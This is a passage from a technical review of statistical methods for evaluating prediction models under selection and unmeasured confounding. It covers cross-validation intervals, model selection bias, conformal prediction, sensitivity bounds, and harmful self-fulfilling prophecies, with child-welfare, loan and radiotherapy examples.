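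Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* with 1,000 simulated datasets of 90 cases. The cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the fitted models' true errors averaged 0.851, but the estimate from a given dataset was almost unrelated to the true error of the model fitted to it.

The usual interval treats the losses as independent and can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a sparse logistic regression with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

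Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeatedly holds out one part of the data, runs cross-validation on the rest and compares its estimate with the error on the held-out part. The average squared gap, minus the noise in the held-out error, measures how far off cross-validation tends to be. With 100 cases and 20 predictors, this lowered the intervals' miss rate from 18% to 8%. On 50 records from a real dataset of American communities, it lowered the rate from 24% to 14%. It needs about 1,000 times as many model fits, which would be slow for a method whose final regression takes minutes.

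Results for larger samples are more encouraging. In 2020, Bayle, Bayle and colleagues proved in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* that the simple interval is valid in large samples if the learning method is stable enough. Stability here means that replacing one training case barely changes the losses on new cases, apart from a shift common to all of them. The interval is for the average error of the models fitted in the cross-validation rounds, given their training sets. In experiments with stable settings and 700 to 11,000 cases, the intervals contained this average error about 95% of the time.

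The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Bates and colleagues mostly study small samples with many predictors, where stability may fail, and they consider different targets. They also expect the simple interval to improve when there are more cases per predictor and more regularization.

The theorem of Bayle and colleagues plausibly also covers Algorithm 6, because an error score, like an ordinary loss, depends on one case and on functions trained on the others. The theorem allows the training cases to be used in different ways. The nuisance functions would also have to be stable, and the bias from their errors would still have to be negligible. The target would be the average error of the four models, so the correction for averaging them would still apply.

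Stability matters more when comparing two methods than when estimating the error of one. When Bayle and colleagues weakened the regularization of a neural network and grew deeper trees in a random forest, tests of whether one method beat another gave too many false positives, but intervals for each method's error remained accurate. Subtracting one method's losses from the other's removes most of the ordinary noise, so variation from unstable training makes up a larger share of what is left. A paired comparison is therefore most trustworthy for models fixed in advance, as in Algorithm 5.

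*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) develops limit theorms for the average error of the fitted models, which matters to an agency with one model to release. It also develops them for the expected error of the training procedure, which a researcher cares about when recommending a method.

The bootstrap is another way to get a standard error, but resampling the cases before splitting them creates duplicates, and copies of one case can land in both the training and the test part. In the example with 90 cases, Cai and colleagues found that this lowered the estimated error by 0.8 standard deviations. This procedure is also slow, since 400 resamples with 200 splits each require 80,000 fitted models.

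Their version splits the original cases first and then gives each case a random weight, so no case is on both sides of a split. It also statistically separates the variation between resamples from the variation between splits, which cuts the number of fits to about 8,000. It works for measures such as the AUC that aren't simple averages over cases. However, *Improved Small-Sample Estimation of Nonlinear Cross-Validated Prediction Metrics* reports that bootstrap-based methods often fail for such measures.

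With tens of thousands of records, a separate test set is simpler. It avoids most of these problems and leaves only slightly less data for training. But if the county then retrains the chosen model on all its records, the interval still describes the old model. Bates and colleagues show that this interval is slightly too narrow for the new model, though they don't consider this a practical concern.

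### Choosing the best of several models

The lowest of several estimated errors is usually too low, so its confidence interval is misleading too. Suppose a county tests ten equally good models and the estimates of their prediction errors are independent. The lowest estimate is on average 1.5 standard errors below the truth, and its 95% interval covers the true error only about 78% of the time. With 20 models, coverage falls to 60%.

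Positive correlation between the estimates reduces this bias, so a long list of near-identical models causes less bias than a short list of very different ones.

If the county has too few cases to retest the winning model on new ones, it can widen all the intervals so that they hold simultaneously. For ten models, replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.81 guarantees at least 95% simultaneous coverage, provided that each interval would be valid on its own.

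*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) bounds how far cross-validation can understate the error when an analyst searches many candidates. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Among candidates with the same cross-validation error, the most stable one has the strongest guarantee, which suggests using stability to break ties.

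Often we can't tell from the data which model is best. A model selection confidence set, one of the applications in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, keeps every model that we can't show to be worse than the best. In the running example, the set would contain 0.40 and exclude 0.28. For the Allegheny calls, it would very likely contain both the plug-in and the doubly robust model, and the county could choose whichever is easier to explain.

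### An interval for one family's outcome

The interval $0.240 \pm 0.0075$ describes an average over all families. With four times as many test families, it would be half as wide, but the outcome for any one family would be just as uncertain. Each family in the example has a 40% chance of a new referral, so a prediction set that contains the actual outcome 95% of the time has to include both "yes" and "no".

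Conformal prediction is a general way to construct intervals for individual outcomes. It measures how far a model's predictions were from the outcomes of held-out cases and uses a high percentile of those distances as the margin for new cases. Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan (2023), in *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects*, adapt this method to treatment effects. Because nobody can observe an individual's treatment effect, they measure the distances to pseudo-outcomes instead. They assume known propensities and prove that doubly robust pseudo-outcomes give valid intervals when the target coverage is high enough. The intervals are valid because pseudo-outcomes vary more than the real effects, but this extra variation also tends to make the intervals wide.

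In the running example, the same procedure gives a wide interval for a single family. At least 95% of the pseudo-outcomes lie within 2.2 of the prediction 0.40, so the interval runs from $-1.8$ to 2.6. This is uninformative because it includes both possible outcomes, 0 and 1. Individual intervals are more useful for numerical outcomes such as costs or blood pressure. The method of Barnatchez and colleagues targets such outcomes directly when some confounders are unavailable at the time of use.

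## Unmeasured confounding, and what a low error does not show

All the methods so far assume exchangeability, and Coston and colleagues warn that valid predictions may be impossible without it. Suppose the county in the running example never recorded what callers alleged, so the data contain no $Z$. Screeners still heard the allegations and acted on them.

The county now estimates a propensity of 0.5 for every family and a return rate of 0.28 after a screen-out. Treatment-conditional regression gives 0.28 as before, and now the other methods do too, but the right answer is still 0.40. The plug-in method assigns 0.28 to every family and averages. Weighting counts each of the 140 new referrals twice, which gives $280/1000 = 0.28$. The doubly robust correction is zero because the residuals average zero.

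The doubly robust evaluation fails as well. The table shows what it reports with 2,000 test families.

| | Allegation recorded | Allegation missing |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the prediction 0.28 | 0.2544 ± 0.0166 | 0.2016 ± 0.0122 |
| Error of the prediction 0.40 | 0.2400 ± 0.0075 | 0.2160 ± 0.0056 |
| First error minus second | 0.0144 ± 0.0090 | −0.0144 ± 0.0067 |

Without the allegation, the evaluation ranks the wrong prediction as better, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The intervals are also narrower, because no family now has a weight above 2, while screened-out grave calls used to have a weight of 5.

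The checks in earlier sections would not catch this. Error regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all give 0.2016, and more test cases would only narrow the interval around this wrong number. Both nuisance functions are correct for these records, since the county screened out half of the families and 28% of those came back. Double robustness and cross-fitting deal with errors in estimating such functions, so they cannot detect a missing confounder.

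Such a failure is rarely visible in real data, but Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, could check their estimates against an experiment. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices and let other users choose whether to use it. Young and Dillon estimated the feature's effect from the second group with carefully tuned, cross-fitted doubly robust methods. For a general measure of device performance, their estimate matched the experiment. For the outcome that the feature targeted, they estimated a 54% fall, while the experiment showed 43%. Their estimate was barely better than a plain comparison of users with and without the feature, and they suspect a missing confounder. The analyses of the two outcomes used the same devices and recorded variables, so the same data can be good enough for one outcome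 and not for another.

### How far off the prediction can be

The target is an average over the cases that received $a$ and the cases that did not:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nu(v) &= P(A=a \mid V=v)\,\omega(v) + P(A\neq a \mid V=v)\,E[Y^a \mid V=v, A\neq a] \\
&= \omega(v) + P(A\neq a \mid V=v)\,\delta(v),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\omega(v)$ is the mean outcome among the selected cases, as before, and $\delta(v) = E[Y^a \mid V=v, A\neq a] - \omega(v)$. The records determine everything here except $\delta(v)$, the gap in mean $Y^a$ between unselected and selected cases. If that gap is at most $\Delta$ in either direction, then

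$$|\nu(v) - \omega(v)| \leq P(A\neq a \mid V=v)\,\Delta.$$

In the example, the investigated families had 100 mild calls and 400 grave ones, so 52% of them would have come back if screened out. The gap is $0.52 - 0.28 = 0.24$, which makes the true overall rate $0.28 + 0.5 \times 0.24 = 0.40$. A county that assumed $\Delta = 0.24$ would report a range from 0.16 to 0.40, whose upper end is the true rate. If it also assumed that screeners had investigated the riskier families, the range would narrow to 0.28 to 0.40.

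With no assumptions, the unknown rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so $\nu$ could be anything from 0.14 to 0.64. The width of this range equals the share of cases that did not receive the decision. In the LendingClub data, the lender funded about 14% of applications, so the range for the overall default rate would be about 86 percentage points wide.

The same bound applies when the records contain only some of the confounders. If the gap is at most $\Delta$ among cases with the same $V$ and $Z$, then $\nu(v)$ lies within $P(A\neq a \mid V=v)\,\Delta$ of the function that the plug-in and doubly robust methods estimate. Recording another confounder can make a smaller $\Delta$ believable, but it doesn't change the multiplier.

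### Bounds on predictions and on their errors

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this idea for yes-or-no outcomes and let the limits on the gap vary from case to case. One version assumes that the risk among unselected cases is between $\underline\Gamma$ and $\overline\Gamma$ times the risk among selected cases with the same recorded characteristics. In the example, the true ratio is $0.52/0.28$, or about 1.86. Setting $\underline\Gamma = 1$ and $\overline\Gamma = 2$ puts $\nu$ between 0.28 and 0.42.

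The limits still have to be estimated, and doubly robust pseudo-outcomes are useful again here. Let $\hat\mu$ now be the regression of $Y$ among selected cases, which no longer equals the mean of $Y^a$ among all cases. The pseudo-outcome for the upper limit is

$$\hat\psi + (\overline\Gamma - 1)\left[\mathbf{1}\{A\neq a\}\,\hat\mu + \mathbf{1}\{A=a\}\,\frac{1-\hat\pi}{\hat\pi}\,(Y-\hat\mu)\right].$$

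Rambachan and colleagues regress it on all the recorded covariates. Under runtime confounding, one could regress it on $V$ alone. As before, the extra error from the first stage depends on a product of the two nuisance errors. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 covariates, the method's error was 1.9% above an oracle's, compared with 18.4% for a plug-in version. But the analyst chooses $\overline\Gamma$, and more data will not correct a bad choice.

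Bounds on the risk also give bounds on a model's error. For a prediction $s$, the mean squared error is the average of $s^2 + (1-2s)Y^a$. A higher risk among unselected cases therefore raises the error where $s$ is below 0.5 and lowers it where $s$ is above 0.5. The upper bound uses whichever risk limit gives the larger error for each case. With $\overline\Gamma = 2$, the prediction of 0.28 in the example has an error between 0.2016 and 0.2632, and the prediction of 0.40 has an error between 0.2160 and 0.2440.

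These ranges overlap, but the comparison depends on only one unknown, $\nu$. The prediction 0.40 has the lower error whenever $\nu$ is above 0.34, halfway between the two predictions, which happens if investigated families have more than 1.43 times the risk of screened-out ones. County staff may be able to judge whether their screeners are that good at spotting risk.

True and false positive rates are harder to bound because the unknown gap appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Rambachan and colleagues convert the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve.

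### Outcomes seen only for approved loans

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The outcome was default within five months, which the bank could observe only for funded loans. It funded about a third of the applications, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted.

A loan is funded only if the bank approves the application and the applicant accepts the terms. Even if the bank recorded everything its staff considered, it might not know that an applicant had a better offer from a competitor. Safer applicants probably get more such offers, so funded applicants could be riskier than unfunded ones. The loan analysis nevertheless set $\underline\Gamma = 1$ throughout, which assumes that unfunded applicants are at least as risky as funded ones with the same records.

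Allowing for confounding changed which applicants looked risky. If the bank funded only the lowest-scoring third of applications, switching from an ordinary score to the upper limit at $\overline\Gamma = 2$ would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The upper limit multiplies the ordinary risk by $1 + (\overline\Gamma-1)(1-\pi)$, so it raises the risk by 90% for a kind of applicant that the bank funds a tenth of the time, but by only 10% for a kind it funds nine-tenths of the time.

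They also evaluated a score trained on funded loans:

| Measure | No unrecorded confounding | With confounding allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 ($\overline\Gamma = 2$) |
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 ($\overline\Gamma = 1.5$) |

The errors are puzzlingly high. If 2% of funded loans default, predicting a zero probability of default for every funded loan gives an error of only 0.02. Either the score's probabilities are far too high or the evaluation data contain a larger share of defaults. The width of the ranges is more informative here than their level.

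Assuming no unrecorded confounding, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. The bounds for the two groups start to overlap only at $\overline\Gamma = 1.69$, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level. Someone who doubts the disparity would therefore have to argue that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same records. The two groups had almost the same AUC under the assumption of no unrecorded confounding.

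Child-welfare records contain slightly more information than loan records, because the county sees what happens after an investigation, while a bank sees no repayment outcome for a loan it refuses. Of the 500 investigated families in the example, 50 were referred again. If an investigation never causes a new referral, those 50 would also have been referred again after a screen-out, which raises the lower bound on $\nu$ from 0.14 to $(140+50)/1000 = 0.19$.

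### Justifying a limit on confounding

A bound is only as credible as the limit it assumes. Many older methods limit how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the decisions. Rambachan and colleagues argue that this influence is hard to assess when judges, doctors or loan applicants made the decisions, and prefer to limit the difference in outcomes. The 2026 sensitivity analysis in *Vector incremental treatment effects* similarly limits a ratio of risks, for outcomes between 0 and 1.

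Sometimes a related outcome is available for everyone. For example, a lender may be able to see whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 6% of them did, and 3% of funded applicants defaulted on either the card or the loan but not both. If the two outcomes would also differ for 3% of rejected applicants, between 3% and 9% of them would have defaulted on the loan. We can't test the assumption that the outcomes differ equally often in both groups, but it may be easier to defend than a ratio picked by hand.

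Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can give tighter limits. Suppose the county assigns calls to screeners at random, and one lenient screener screens out all the mild calls and 80% of the grave ones. Per 1,000 families, this screener screens out 900, of whom $100 + 240 = 340$ come back. Anywhere from none to all of the other 100 would have come back if screened out, so $\nu$ is between 0.34 and 0.44. This range contains the true value and rules out 0.28, although nobody recorded an allegation. Each screener's decisions give a range, and the true value must lie in all of them. This holds only if a screen-out has the same consequences whoever makes it.

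Another common approach is to ask whether a missing confounder as strong as the strongest recorded one would overturn the result. This worked poorly for Young and Dillon because it made their biased estimate for the targeted outcome look more robust than their accurate estimate for the general outcome. To reduce the estimated effect on the targeted outcome to zero, a confounder would have needed to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, compared with 1.3% for the general outcome.

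The reason is that the check tests whether the effect could be zero, and the targeted effect was so large that even a substantial bias left it far from zero. For a risk prediction, the size of the effect matters as well as its sign. Young and Dillon also tried a hypothetical confounder as strong as device usage, the strongest confounder for the general outcome. It moved the estimate by only about one percentage point, while the actual error was about eleven.

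*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) explains that comparing a trial with observational records gives a lower bound on confounding, the smallest amount that could explain the difference between them. A trial can therefore show that a county's $\Delta$ is too small, but it is much harder to show that $\Delta$ is large enough.

### When the data do not support a weighted evaluation

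*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* shows how these problems can appear together in a large dataset. The study used British primary-care records of four million people to predict ten-year cardiovascular risk under different treatments. Its preferred model had an average calibration error of only 0.001, but this was measured against event times calculated from assumed treatment effects.

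They then tried the weighted evaluation of Keogh and Van Geloven, which does not assume those effects. The model now appeared miscalibrated, in the same direction for men and women. But the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was a small fraction of the number of patients. When the researchers estimated the treatment effects under the same assumptions, the effects were reversed. This suggests that doctors had treated patients who were at higher risk for reasons missing from the records.

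The researchers concluded that the data supported neither positivity nor exchangeability, so the apparent miscalibration doesn't show that the model is wrong. The calibration error of 0.001 doesn't show that the model is right either, because that figure depends on the assumed effects. The reversed effects are the most useful result because they can be checked against what is already known from trials. Other analysts could run this check wherever trials have established the direction of an effect.

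### Accurate predictions and harmful decisions

Even if all these problems are solved and a model predicts accurately, using it can still make outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

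With some invented numbers, suppose half of the patients have each kind of tumour:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | Average survival | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Survival when only slow-growing tumours do | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

After deployment, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises, because the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients the model labelled as likely to die.

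The formal result covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the single predictor are all binary. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new rule treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment does not lower the chance of the outcome in either predictor group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The new rule is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that is worse off with it. A rule can therefore be harmful even though its AUC does not fall after deployment, and a high AUC on historical data does not prevent this.

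AUC can fall because a treatment works. Suppose two equally sized groups of patients have heart-attack risks of 30% and 10% without a preventive drug. If the hospital starts giving the drug to the higher-risk group and halves their risk, the overall risk falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

Calibration is no better as a test of benefit. Under the same conditions, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration would deteriorate because the model predicts 50% survival for patients who now have a 20% chance, but it would also deteriorate if the model had helped patients.

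These conditions are restrictive, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave richer predictors and mixed past policies to future work. The theorem doesn't cover a county whose screeners already investigate some families and not others. The example alone still shows that good discrimination after deployment doesn't establish benefit.

Counterfactual evaluation addresses one part of this problem by testing whether a prediction is right for a stated decision. The hospital's model correctly predicted survival with radiotherapy, and an evaluation under that decision would have confirmed this. But the hospital also needed to know survival without radiotherapy. Because the hospital had treated everyone, positivity failed, and none of the estimators in earlier sections could have estimated it.

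Choosing well requires predictions under both decisions. Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy (2024), in *Intervention effects based on potential benefit*, add that an agency able to reach only some people should consider which decision each person would otherwise get. Their priority score multiplies the size of the effect by the chance that a person would otherwise get the worse option. In the running example, an investigation lowers the chance of a new referral by 0.5 after a grave call and by 0.1 after a mild one. But screeners already investigate 80% of grave calls and only 20% of mild ones, so the scores are $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ and $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The gains from intervening are therefore nearly equal, even though the effect is five times as large for grave calls.

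Even if the predictions are correct under both decisions, we can't tell from them how staff will use them. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the tool to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but other policies may have changed at the same time.
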